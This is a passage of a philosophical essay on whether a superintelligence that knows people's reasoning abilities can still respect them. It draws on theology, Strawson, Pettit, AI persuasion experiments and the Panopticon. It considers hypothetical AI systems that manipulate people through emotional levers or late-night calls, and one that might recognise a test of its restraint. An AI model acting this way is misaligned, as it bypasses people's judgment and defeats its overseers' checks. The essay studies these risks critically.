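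They also imagine beings who can read a mind from a passing glance, or see through walls. These beings would do no more to anyone's body or property than ordinary people do by looking, so on this view they could learn everything about everyone without violating any rights. Stopping them might mean imprisoning them or surgically removing their extra senses, which would be hard to justify. A superintelligence that could tell from ordinary conversation how well people reason would be rather like these beings.

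The argument counts more against privacy than against opacity respect. Carter's basic requirement is that people refrain from using what they know, and Persson and Savulescu agree that using information is an action for which a person can be at fault.

In *Privacy and Control*, Davison (1997) says it is wrong to learn private things deliberately and without consent. But if someone leaves a letter from a confidential personnel file on his desk by mistake, he thinks he has no duty not to believe what he reads. In his view, the privacy of the person in the file is compromised but nobody has violated it, just as a falling tree can injure a man without violating his rights. This excuse covers only information that arrives by accident, and much of what a superintelligence learned would reach it because somebody had built it to learn.

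A machine also has options that a person lacks. The clerk who saw the psychologist's report can't wipe it from her memory, but a machine might delete a stored score, or never record one. This has limited effect, because a machine that deletes Idris's score can still work it out. If they talk again the next morning, it will probably arrive at a similar figure. Removing that ability could make the machine worse at understanding what he asks for.

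A more promising approach is to let a part of the observer that lacks the information make the decision, and people already do this. Universities put numbers instead of names on exam scripts, so a lecturer can't connect a script with what she knows about the student who wrote it. In many drug trials, the pharmacist knows which patients are taking the real drug, but the doctor who judges whether they are getting better doesn't.

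Engineers might divide a superintelligence in the same way. One part would talk with people and understand them, and another would allocate the stalls, seeing only a short form for each applicant. The form for Idris might give his waiting time, 60 days, and a yes or no to whether he is above the threshold. Applicants at 0.51 and 0.99 would both get a yes. The allocating part would then know nothing about their agency except what Carter thinks everyone above the threshold has equally.

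The system as a whole still knows Idris's score, and someone might object to that. But a state's hospitals hold memory test results that its parking office never sees, and few people think this insults the patients. A better objection is that the knowing part might fill in the form. If the form has a box for other remarks, the score can get through in other words, just as anonymous marking fails when a lecturer recognises the handwriting. A very clever deciding part might also work out the score from a misspelt address. Separation is safest when the form is short, when people who don't know the scores have designed it, and when the deciding part can't ask for more information.

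When exams are marked anonymously, any respect is shown by the university, which hid the names and could look them up at any time. The lecturer isn't ignoring the names, because she doesn't know them. Similarly, if a superintelligence kept what it knows about a person from the part of itself that makes decisions, the respect would lie in the whole system keeping its parts separate when it could join them. The deciding part wouldn't be showing restraint, because it wouldn't have the information.

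### A rule for one district

An observer can use its knowledge of people's capacities when writing a rule, even if it never uses that knowledge when applying the rule. Suppose a town pays its residents a heating grant. Ruth, Tomas and Hedda are all above the threshold of 0.5, so they have the same claim to opacity. The observer expects Hedda to spend the cash on something else within a week, and it would like to give her heating vouchers instead. It can't openly give vouchers to everyone below 0.6, so it adopts the rule that residents of Quarry get vouchers and everyone else gets cash.

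| Resident | Capacity | District | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | Harbour | cash |
| Tomas | 0.7 | Mill | cash |
| Hedda | 0.55 | Quarry | vouchers |

This rule passes the earlier test, which requires that treatment stay the same when only a person's capacity changes. Hedda would still get vouchers if her capacity were 0.95, and Ruth would get them too if she moved to Quarry. But the observer chose Quarry only because Hedda lives there and her capacity is 0.55. If Tomas had been at 0.55 and Hedda at 0.7, the observer would have chosen Mill.

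The obvious repair is to apply the test to the choice of rule as well. Let R be the rule that the observer adopts when the residents' capacities are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, with all other facts about them held fixed. Then we can require that

R(c₁, …, cₙ) = R(c₁′, …, cₙ′) whenever all the capacities are at or above t.

The Quarry rule fails, because exchanging Tomas's capacity with Hedda's would have produced a different rule.

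Without some requirement of this kind, a rule could single out anybody. Each yes-or-no fact that is true of half the population can halve the number of people a rule covers, so 33 unrelated facts of this sort would be enough to pick out one person from eight billion. None of them would need to be about ability. The observer could probably also find a respectable public reason for each rule, such as the state of the gas meters in Quarry.

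Lawmakers have tried similar things. The American constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down an act that cut off the pay of three government employees. Congress had named them, but the court said a law could also be a bill of attainder if it picked out people by an easily recognised description. Judges in such cases can read the debates to find out whom the legislators had in mind, but they might have no comparable record if a superintelligence wrote the rule.

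Forbidden information can also return unintentionally. The best-known case is COMPAS, the program that scored Brisha Borden. Susienka explains that some of the data it uses stand in for race, so it has disproportionately identified Black people as high risk. It also raised false alarms about Black defendants more often, and more often missed White defendants who went on to reoffend. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of these criticisms. Susienka points out that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to learn it.

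People's capacities could influence a rule in the same way. A program searching for the rule that got the most grant money spent on heating might choose one based on districts or shopping habits that tend to go with poor planning, even if nobody had told it to look for poor planners. The stronger requirement also covers this case, because it depends on whether the rule would have been different if people's capacities had been different, regardless of what anybody intended.

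If the observer chose rules from group statistics alone, it would no longer have Hedda in mind, but other problems would remain. Suppose it looks only at district averages, finds 0.8 in Harbour, 0.74 in Mill and 0.68 in Quarry, and gives Quarry the vouchers. A Quarry resident at 0.95 now gets vouchers because of her neighbours, and she arguably has a better complaint than Hedda, about whom the observer was at least right. The rule also still depends on how able the residents are. And averages can reveal an individual's capacity. If the ten people in Hedda's street average 0.7, their capacities add up to 7, so if the other nine add up to 6.45, hers must be 0.55.

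Statistics about the whole population are less troubling. A council might shorten a form because one adult in ten gets lost in it, and that figure would stay the same if any two adults swapped capacities. So perhaps the requirement should be weaker, and allow the choice of rule to depend on how many people there are at each level of capacity, but not on which people they are. The Quarry rule fails this too, and so does the rule based on district averages, since swapping a Quarry resident's capacity with a Harbour resident's can change both averages.

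The weaker requirement seems close to what opacity respect needs, but it is slightly awkward for Carter, who approves of indirect policies such as a universal basic income. A government meets the requirement if it introduces a basic income because poor people need money, but not if it does so because low earners tend to be worse at planning. The second reason relies on a link between capacity and income, which would disappear if we shuffled people's capacities at random. Carter could perhaps accept that only one of the governments acts respectfully even though their payments are identical, since he thinks that respect depends on the reasons for treating people as one does. But it would mean that some supporters of basic income support it disrespectfully.

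### Choosing to leave people alone

Irena owns a flower shop and is thinking of leasing a second. She uses a superintelligence for her accounts. It foresees that if it says nothing, she will sign the lease and lose most of her savings within two years, and that if it mentions how few people walk past the second shop, she won't sign. It decides this is none of its business and says nothing.

A human accountant who stayed silent would be leaving the decision to Irena, because he wouldn't know how things would turn out. The superintelligence has compared two futures, and its silence brings about one as surely as a warning would bring about the other. So it may seem that it can't leave Irena alone, because she gets the life it picked whether or not it warns her.

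An older argument that foreknowledge takes away freedom depends on the knower being infallible. *A philosophical defence of limited foreknowledge open theism* gives a version based on the work of the philosopher Nelson Pike. If God believed a thousand years ago that you would read a certain page today, and God can't be mistaken, then to do anything else you would have to make God's belief false or change the past, and you can't do either. A superintelligence could be mistaken, and Irena might surprise it. The difficulty about Irena's lease would remain even if she were completely free, because it requires only good forecasts and some power to affect what she does.

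Davison argues that trusting someone requires a lack of control over what happens, but not ignorance of it. He can trust his five-year-old nephew not to eat some candy while he is out, even if he knows the boy will eat it, and he can truthfully say afterwards that his nephew let him down. He may be right that knowledge alone doesn't destroy trust. But he could have put the candy in a cupboard. Since he left it out knowing what would happen, one might think he was teaching the boy a lesson rather than trusting him. Although he let his nephew choose, he still controlled whether the boy faced the choice. A superintelligence would almost always be in this position, able to foresee a person's choice and to prevent it from arising.

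We can still distinguish restraint from management by asking whether the observer's choice depends on its forecast. A good manager leaves a team alone when the work is going well and steps in when it isn't. If the superintelligence kept quiet because it compared the two futures and preferred the one in which Irena learns from an expensive mistake, it was managing her. If it would have kept quiet because she hadn't asked, whether the second shop was going to fail or make her rich, it was showing restraint. It knew the outcome but didn't select it, because it treated her right to decide as an exclusionary reason, which ruled out weighing the forecast.

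Exam boards face a small version of this problem. A board that sets the pass mark after seeing the results is choosing who passes, so boards often set it beforehand. Suppose a board sets it at 50 in June and learns in July that one candidate scored 49. If it keeps to 50, it knowingly fails him when it could have passed him. But it fails him because the mark is 50, and it would fail anyone else with 49. A mind that foresaw every result could never set a rule without knowing its effects. The best it could do would be to choose rules for reasons that didn't depend on those results, or to let people who didn't know the results choose the rules.

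Silence is at least a natural default. But if Irena asks about the lease, the superintelligence has to answer or refuse, and refusing will also have an effect. Suppose it can think of ten accurate answers of about the same length, and she would sign after hearing four of them but not the other six. It could choose one at random, which would give her a 40 per cent chance of signing and leave even the superintelligence unsure of the outcome until it chose. But she asked for advice, and she could reasonably feel that a randomly chosen answer wasn't advice. It would do better to give the clearest and most complete answer, by the standards it would use for anyone who asked the question. She could accept that reason for the wording, but she might not accept being told that it had chosen the wording to get her to sign.

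If the superintelligence foresaw that a faulty boiler in the second shop would kill her, it would be monstrous not to tell her. So there have to be exceptions, and she can then infer from each silence that the forecast wasn't bad enough to count as one. Her friends are in much the same position, since they would also warn her about the boiler and might keep quiet about the lease. Exceptions that are few, known in advance and the same for everybody seem compatible with leaving people alone. But if they grew to include anything she might regret, the superintelligence would no longer be holding back.

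A superintelligence might leave people alone because it calculated that they do better that way. Their independence would then be one of its methods, and it would presumably give the method up if the calculation changed. For its restraint to be more than light management, it would have to think of people's independence as a mother thinks of her grown-up son's. She may be pleased that he does better for running his own life, but she doesn't think his right to run it lapses in a bad year. It would help if people had chosen the policy of restraint themselves. The superintelligence would no doubt have foreseen their vote, and might even have influenced it, but a vote it had only foreseen would still be theirs.

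### The God who sees everything

Philosophers and theologians have long argued about whether a God who knows everything about people could respect them. In *Worldmaking knowledge*, Reichel uses the doctrine of divine omniscience to think about digital technology, and doubts that privacy is the biggest issue it raises.

For Kant, God's knowledge of people's inner lives makes it possible to judge them justly. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he argues that a state can make laws only about outward actions. A community formed for the sake of virtue would need a lawgiver who could also judge the dispositions behind people's actions and give each person what she deserved. Only God could do this, because only God could know people's hearts. So Kant also limits human rulers to outward actions, and he permits complete exposure only before a perfect judge.

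Nietzsche thought even this was too much. In the preface he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, a little girl asks her mother whether it is true that God is present everywhere, and says she finds this indecent. He recommends her attitude to philosophers who want to see everything naked. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the ugliest man has killed God because God saw everything, including what he was most ashamed of, and pitied him for it. Both object to God's looking rather than to what he might do with the information, so a promise not to use it wouldn't satisfy them.

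Lackey (1984), in *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy*, turns this sort of discomfort into a dilemma. He argues that the right to privacy derives from a right to moral autonomy, which people have even against God. If God knows everything, he violates that right without justification. If he limits his knowledge out of respect for it, he can't be the perfect and final judge that religious tradition, like Kant, requires.

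In "God and Privacy" (1992), Margaret Falls-Corbitt and F. Michael McLain argue that God holds back from knowing what people want to keep private. They assume that God gave people free choice so that they could develop good character and close relationships, and that what people owe one another is some guide to how God acts. People owe one another respect for autonomy, which means letting a person's choices largely determine what happens to her. If she doesn't want others to know something about her, they have a reason not to find out. God has the same reason, so he lets her decide whether and when to disclose herself to him.

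They add that without privacy God's purposes would fail. People become intimate by freely telling one another about themselves, and nobody can do this in quite the same way with a God who already knows what they will say. Someone who believes that God observes her every thought will never learn whether God trusts her. She will find it harder to consider repugnant ideas, as serious moral thinking sometimes requires, than if God listened only when she asked him to. She may also come to regard her private thoughts as a performance, and take less responsibility for them because they no longer seem hers alone.

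Davison replies that God couldn't do this even if he wanted to. On the traditional view, God keeps every person in existence from moment to moment and cooperates in everything she does, so it is hard to see how he could not know everything about her. Since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, God has no duty to be ignorant. This argument might not apply to another conception of God, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which a perfect being has the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence. Such a being might lack some knowledge if having it would reduce the other two. Davison thinks the traditional God can still respect people by not telling the neighbours what he knows and by typically not interfering with their choices. An observer that can't avoid knowing people's capacities is in a similar position, and can only decline to disclose or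 use what it knows.

Davison also thinks that intimacy can survive complete knowledge. Parents who have found out what a child did will often ask him about it anyway, so that he can own up, and he may be aware that they know. Davison quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that God ordinarily knows people as he knows earthworms and cabbages, but that someone who becomes aware of this and assents to it is known as a person. The child's confession can change his relationship with his parents without telling them anything new. Irena might similarly tell the superintelligence why she wants a second shop, though it had already worked out her reasons.

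Davison is less convincing about private thought. He expects that someone who believes God knows her thoughts will feel more responsible for them, as people do for actions that others can see. That is plausible for spite or envy. But people often need time to develop half-formed ideas without being held responsible for them, and many couldn't write a first draft with somebody reading over their shoulder. Davison responds to the claim that considering the unthinkable would be easier without an audience by saying that some people have managed it while believing that God was watching. This shows that it is possible, but if a superintelligence were watching millions of people, it would matter a great deal how many of them found it too hard.

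His last objection is that God would need to know which facts were private in order to avoid them, and what people regard as private is itself revealing. People have partly solved this problem with closed doors and sealed envelopes, which mark something as private without revealing what is inside. An observer could rely on the same signs, or ask.

More recently, Persson and Savulescu have used the idea of an all-knowing God to argue against a right to privacy. They say that if people had a moral right that others not acquire information about them, God would violate it constantly and so couldn't be morally perfect. They consider this nearly conclusive evidence that no such right exists, since God's methods are presumably unobjectionable and he puts what he knows to the best use. They also think an omnipotent being should be able to limit its knowledge if goodness required it.

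Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, uses that last claim against them. If God can't avoid knowing everything, he does nothing wrong by knowing it. If he can avoid it, he is perfectly good and so won't know something when knowing it would violate someone's right, unless something more important overrides that right. Either way, it doesn't follow that people have no right to privacy. Lundgren adds that the right might hold only against other human beings, since one might think that a dog in the room doesn't affect anyone's privacy either. Elliott and Soifer (2017), in *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, likewise argue that God has both an excuse and a justification for constantly observing people.

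### Where a machine differs from God

None of these defences transfers easily to a superintelligence. God is excused because he can't help knowing. A superintelligence might be unable to help it too, but that wouldn't excuse the people who built it, since they could have built something else. God is justified because he is perfectly good, which implies that it was permissible for him to look into someone's mind. We could justify a machine in this way only if we had some independent reason to think that it was good.

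Believers don't usually treat God's goodness as a hypothesis to test. They may doubt that he exists, or struggle to understand what he does, but a God who kept notes to manipulate them wouldn't be the God they trust. A superintelligence, though, could have bad aims. Its owners might also want to read its estimate of Idris, and thieves might steal it. So Davison's assurance that God doesn't pass on what he knows has no equivalent for a machine.

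God and a superintelligence might also know people in different ways. Zagzebski (2026), in *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness*, argues that God must grasp every conscious state from the inside, as the person who has it does. She thinks that each self is unique and that no system of general terms can capture one. If she is right, God could know why Irena wants the second shop without seeing her as a case of overconfidence, because he would know her reasons as she has them. A superintelligence that worked from Irena's accounts and conversations would know her from the outside, by classifying her in general terms. Its knowledge would be closer to that of the official who explained why a woman had refused an offer for her house. Complete knowledge from the inside might leave a person's agency intact where an accurate model of her didn't, though this depends on a view of consciousness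 that many philosophers would dispute.

A believer can't check whether God has stopped listening, as Falls-Corbitt and McLain suggest he sometimes does. People would be better off with the machine in this respect, because its owners could at least try to check whether it was holding back. They could send it two applications that differed only in how capable the applicant seemed, and compare the replies. But if it could read people well enough to make its restraint worth checking, it might also recognise the test.

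## Does being fully known turn people into managed objects?

An observer that never acted on what it knew about people might still see them differently from the way they see one another. Strawson's idea of an objective attitude comes from his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). In one of his examples, a man treads on your hand. It hurts as much if he does it by accident as if he does it out of contempt, but you will resent him only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness all respond to people's goodwill or ill will. Strawson thinks that dealing with someone as a participant in ordinary life largely means being open to such feelings about him.

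Two kinds of discovery can remove the resentment. You may learn that somebody pushed the man, or that he couldn't see your hand. You then let this act go, but you would still resent the next one if he meant it. Or you may learn that he is four years old, or deluded. You then stop expecting him to answer for himself and start thinking about how to keep your hands out of his way. A commentary from the Open University explains that this view of him, the objective attitude, excludes some feelings about people, and that certain interactions are impossible without them. Strawson says you can fight or negotiate with such a person, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

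Bennett, who argues against imposing behaviour-altering drugs on offenders, describes the objective attitude as dealing with someone as a causal system, whose inputs can be adjusted to get good outputs from a fairly predictable range. This sounds like how a superintelligence would see everybody. Suppose Lena rings her phone company to cancel her contract. A human employee knows almost nothing about her, so he asks her why and responds to what she says. A superintelligence knows that she will stay if it takes four pounds off her bill or mentions that her late father chose the contract, and that she will leave if it honestly agrees that the signal in her street is poor. The company wants her to stay, and an observer that sees only causes has no reason to prefer the honest answer to either of the inputs that would keep her.

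Carter similarly worries that assessment explains agency away, since an official who has traced a refusal to its causes may see little point in answering it. Bennett connects this worry with the Romantic poets and quotes Wordsworth's line "We murder to dissect". He thinks people should keep some kinds of inquiry to their proper places because they erode certain valuable relationships, though he doesn't reject science or recommend ignorance. He values ordinary adult relationships partly because others include you as someone who can do your part without constant supervision. A qualified plumber, for example, doesn't expect the customer to watch him all afternoon. If complete knowledge amounted to constant supervision, everyone would lose this standing at once.

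### Seeing causes and seeing only causes

The argument about Lena depends on the word "only". Strawson thought that determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything people do, would give us no reason to adopt the objective attitude to everyone. Determinism doesn't imply that people always act by accident or in ignorance, or that every adult is deranged or immature, and those are the grounds on which we excuse or exempt people. A superintelligence that could read people completely would merely have found the causes that, if determinism is true, were there all along. If it learned that Lena wants to cancel because the signal in her street is poor, it would have discovered a cause of her decision that is also a good reason for it.

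Strawson was also confident that people are too deeply committed to one another to keep up the objective attitude towards everyone. They can take it briefly towards ordinary adults, to escape the strain of a relationship, to plan a policy, or out of curiosity. A machine might not be committed to people in this way, so it could presumably take the objective attitude towards everyone indefinitely.

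It isn't clear why anyone must choose between the two attitudes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to work out how far they are incompatible, and why. He decided that he had failed, and hoped that showing his failed attempts would prompt Strawson to do better. Strawson praised his account of the main position but didn't take up the problem. A mother who knows that her teenage son is rude because he hasn't slept can be annoyed with him and also send him to bed. If the attitudes can mix in this way, knowing all the causes of someone's behavior wouldn't automatically rule out reactions like her annoyance.

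### An eclipse and a sum

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines that we understand a person's way of thinking well enough to know her every motive, however small, and that we also know every outside event that will affect her. He says we could then calculate her future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that she was free. He explains that the conduct we calculate belongs to the person as she appears in time, while her freedom belongs to her as she is in herself. This is the unobservable self that Williams found too obscure to support equality, and few philosophers now would want to rely heavily on it.

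But we can keep a weaker version of Kant's point without the hidden self. An observer could predict that a good bookkeeper who multiplies 17 by 6 will get 102, either by doing the calculation and trusting her to do it correctly or by tracing every event in her brain. Her answer is equally correct, and equally a response to the figures, whichever method the observer uses. A bookkeeper whose answers nobody could predict would be responding to the figures less well. Similarly, her friends may be certain that she would return a lost wallet, and they are certain because she cares about the reasons for returning it.

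So an observer that could predict everything might still find people reasoning. However, Kant's comparison is about whether the calculated person is free, not how the calculator will treat her. The calculator could predict her actions without ever reasoning with her, as astronomers predict the moon's movements.

### Loved, understood and managed

Tamler Sommers argues in "The Objective Attitude" (2007) that this attitude is less bleak than Strawson and others suggest. He is sympathetic to the view that nobody is morally responsible in the way resentment assumes, so he cares what life without resentment would be like. He thinks we can see people as products of their causes without forgetting that they think, hope and suffer. He also thinks much of what we value in love and affection could survive, because it doesn't depend on holding people responsible.

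This is a good reply to the fear that a knowing observer would be cold, but a weaker one to the fear that it would manage people. Parents adore their two-year-old and still manage her all day, using snacks, distractions and limited choices, such as which of two hats to wear. A superintelligence could feel something like that affection for adults and be gentle with them without treating them as adults.

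Friends and therapists are better examples, because they know a great deal about people and still reason with them. A therapist may know why a patient quarrels with every boss and may be able to predict the next quarrel. She could use this knowledge to steer him into keeping his job. More often, she tells him what she has noticed and asks whether it seems right. He can then think about her explanation, and he may decide that the last boss really was a bully. But the patient chose the therapist and can leave her, she has professional rules to follow, and she sees only an hour of his week. A superintelligence might differ in all these ways.

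### Reasons and whatever works

Pettit's *A Conversive Theory of Respect* explains more clearly what the therapist does right. Unlike other animals, humans can influence one another by presenting evidence for a belief, or by pointing out something attractive about an option, and leaving the other person to make up her mind. Pettit calls this converse. Respecting someone means being firmly committed to treating her as able to take part in converse, rather than trying to produce beliefs and intentions in her by whatever means work.

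Several ways of influencing people are therefore disrespectful. One can remove an option, for example by force, replace it by attaching a threat, or misrepresent it. One can also relegate a person by shunning her, humiliating her, or talking about her as if she weren't in the room. Offers are usually acceptable, since a person can turn them down. Pettit also allows nudges, such as making one choice the default, if some default is unavoidable and the arrangement doesn't mislead anyone. He rules out influence that relies on hidden manipulation.

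Respect, like friendship, must also be robust. A person who offers reasons only when it is convenient is like the machine that allocated flats fairly only for fear of riots. Respect can give way to a greater good, such as saving innocent lives, but not because someone is in a bad mood or sees an easier way to get what he wants.

A council wants Oskar to vaccinate his dog and uses a superintelligence to contact him. The machine calculates that he is 80 per cent likely to agree if it tells him about an outbreak nearby, and 60 per cent likely if it rings at eleven at night, when he agrees to things to get off the phone. It tells him about the outbreak. The next month the council wants him to register the dog, and the machine calculates that he is 50 per cent likely to agree if it gives him honest reasons and 90 per cent likely if it rings late. The machine can make these forecasts and still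 respect Oskar if it gives him honest reasons both times. If it rings late the second time, it was only using what worked, so it wasn't respecting him in the first month either.

One might object that all persuaders fit their reasons to the listener. A union representative talking to a colleague with two small children will mention parental leave before pensions. Pettit's remark that people naturally complain or withdraw when they discover manipulation suggests asking whether the persuader could explain the tailoring without driving the listener away. The representative could say, "I mentioned the leave because you have young children", and her colleague would hardly mind. If the machine told Oskar that it rang at eleven because he gives in when he is tired, he could not be expected to stay on the line. The test doesn't settle every case, since some people resent having anything chosen for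 them, but it separates most tailoring from most manipulation.

On this account, an observer can know people's abilities, and take them into account, while still respecting them. Pettit bases equal respect on adults' capacity to converse, which he thinks they may have equally even if some think more reliably than others. That is debatable, because some people follow an argument much better than others, and he would need something like Carter's reason for ignoring the differences. But if he is right about what respect involves, the machine can know exactly how well Oskar reasons and still respect him, so long as it keeps giving him reasons.

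### What management needs besides knowledge

Besides influence that bypasses Oskar's reasons, a manager may use power, which can undo respect without any special knowledge. Pettit takes an example from Hegel, in which a master tries to talk with his slave as one person to another. Both know that if they disagree, the master can stop talking and use force, so the slave has to watch what he says and keep the master happy, and they never have a real conversation. This can happen even if the master means well and knows nothing about the slave's mind. Pettit doubts that anyone with so much power, however kind, could renounce it reliably enough to convince the people he could use it against. He thinks respect between individuals almost certainly needs laws that limit such power.

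Knowing someone's mind gives an advantage mainly when they don't know yours. Suppose Farid is selling a bicycle and would accept 200 pounds, and Greta would pay up to 300. If neither knows the other's limit, they may settle near 250. If only Greta knows the other's limit, she can offer 201 and refuse to move. She then gets nearly all the benefit of the deal without lying to Farid, threatening him or bypassing his judgment. If Farid also learns her limit, she loses that advantage. Long-married couples are in a similar position, since each may know exactly how to win the other over, and each can usually tell when the other is trying. A superintelligence that could read people would probably be much harder for them to read.

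Knowing someone doesn't let you manage them unless you also have the means to influence them. A biographer may understand a recluse better than the recluse understands himself, but he can't manage a recluse who never reads his letters. Knowledge could still be dangerous if it greatly strengthened an observer that did have the means to influence people. Whether it would is partly an empirical question, and there is now good evidence about one kind of influence.

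### Does knowing someone make her easier to persuade?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue for. People rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

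The researchers tried three ways of giving the models personal information. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial level of agreement and her written explanation of her view. They also trained models on conversations labelled with people's attitudes and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they trained a second model to predict from this information which of several possible replies would persuade the person most. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No version added more than 1 point.

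Other changes had much larger effects. A model instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and one instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so knowing about the person had roughly the same effect as one or two more claims. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their own experience as sympathetic door-to-door campaigners do, worked less well than the plain instruction.

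AI can also persuade strangers better than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to 1,000 pounds. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, in points above a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

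| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Only when the researchers held it to human speed and length did its lead over the coached debaters fall to zero. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims in a conversation instead of 37.

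So most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, which doesn't require knowing the listener well. Human persuaders didn't gain by attending to the individual either. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. People can evidently become easy to influence without being legible to whoever influences them.

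Complete knowledge could add more than half a point. In the 2025 experiments, the models had only an opinion score, a short explanation and a few facts, and facts of that sort barely help a machine tell individuals apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make a case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance that a listener meets the one argument that matters to her. If the last explanation is right, an AI that makes 37 claims because it can't tell which one will move Lena could make just that one if it knew her perfectly. If the others are right, it would gain much less from knowing her.

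Knowledge may also be more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for choosing what to say. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI. At that rate, a campaign that held 1,000 conversations with random voters in a town where half opposed its plan would reach about 500 opponents and win over 240. If it knew who the opponents were, it could talk to 1,000 of them and win over 480. These numbers take the 48 per cent at face value, although some of those people might have changed their minds anyway. But knowing one fact about each voter would double the number of people won over, a far larger gain than personalised messages achieved.

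The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a one-pound bonus to give to Save the Children. Conversations with an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and those with professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision. People in these studies had only one or a few conversations, with strangers. A system they talked to every day could renew its influence before it faded, and they might come to trust it. The researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that nobody has tested whether repeated conversations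 with an AI sustain or add to its effects.

Pettit might have mixed feelings about these results. An AI that persuades people with facts seems to offer them reasons, but people could hardly tell which claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims was nearly unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who receives nearly 300 words at a time, too quickly to check them, may change her mind because of the amount of information rather than its quality. If so, this kind of persuasion partly bypasses her judgment, even if the AI knows nothing about her.

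### Managing oneself

People can also end up managed without anyone persuading them, because they begin to manage themselves. In the late 1780s, Jeremy Bentham proposed a prison he called the Panopticon, with cells arranged in a ring around a central lodge. An inspector in the lodge could see into every cell, but blinds kept the prisoners from seeing him. He couldn't watch them all at once, but he didn't need to, because no prisoner could be sure he wasn't being watched.

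A small calculation explains why this might work. Suppose a prisoner would enjoy whispering to his neighbour, and we value that at 1. The inspector watches any given cell 2 per cent of the time, and the punishment for whispering is as bad as 100. The expected punishment is then 0.02 × 100 = 2, so a calculating prisoner keeps quiet. More generally, he keeps quiet when

p × F > g,

where p is the chance that the inspector sees him, F is the penalty and g is what he gains by whispering. An observer that saw everything would raise p to 1, and any penalty above 1 would then be enough. Complete knowledge would therefore make control cheaper and gentler. The ruler could replace floggings with small fines, or slightly longer waits for an appointment, and people might hardly notice that it was steering them. But if F is zero, it doesn't matter how high p is.

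In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault made the Panopticon a model of modern power. He emphasised that a prisoner who knows he is visible constrains himself, so it hardly matters who is in the inspector's lodge, or whether anybody is. On this account, the belief that they are being watched is enough to control people, even if nobody knows anything about them. A neighbour who secretly times a man's crossword does learn something about him, but she doesn't change how he behaves.

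"AI assessment changes human behavior" (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, *PNAS*, 2025) reports a similar effect in a series of experiments. People who thought a machine was judging them presented themselves as more analytical, and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human to judge them. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities. An applicant who believes this might describe herself as methodical and leave out that she is good at calming angry customers, whether or not the program would have scored it highly.

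These people described themselves differently to an assessor who they thought might choose or reject them, but it would be going too far to say that they had become different. The result fits the calculation above, since something was at stake and they believed they could influence the outcome. It also bears on opacity respect, because analytical ability is close to the agential capacities that Carter wants a government to disregard. If people thought that a superintelligence treated good reasoners better, they would have a motive to perform good reasoning for it constantly. If they believed that it ignored their reasoning ability, they would lose this motive, even though it could still see how well they reasoned.

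Performance would also be less useful in front of an observer that could see through people. Bentham's prisoners had to control only their conduct, not their thoughts. Someone who believed that a machine saw her motives might relax and stop pretending, just as a patient doesn't try to look healthy for a blood test. Or, if the machine rewarded good motives, she might try to have them and begin to police her thoughts as the prisoners policed their conduct. The *PNAS* experiments don't show which is more likely, because the participants apparently thought that self-presentation could still work.

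The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman worried about this deeper change in "Driving to the Panopticon" (1995), an essay prompted by plans to record electronically where cars went. Some of his concerns are about misuse of the records, such as putting pressure on drivers, but others would remain even if nobody misused them. People who grow up in full view may learn to want only what is acceptable to those watching, and so have nothing to hide because they no longer have unusual thoughts. For such people F isn't zero even when there are no punishments, because being seen is itself uncomfortable. It is uncertain how strongly this would apply to a machine that kept its knowledge to itself, since many people are comfortable undressing in front of a cat but few would be in front of a camera.

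### What complete knowledge takes by itself

Suppose an observer knows everything about Lena but has no power over her, never bypasses her judgment, and attaches no rewards or penalties to what it sees. It has no means of managing her, but its knowledge might still take something from their relationship.

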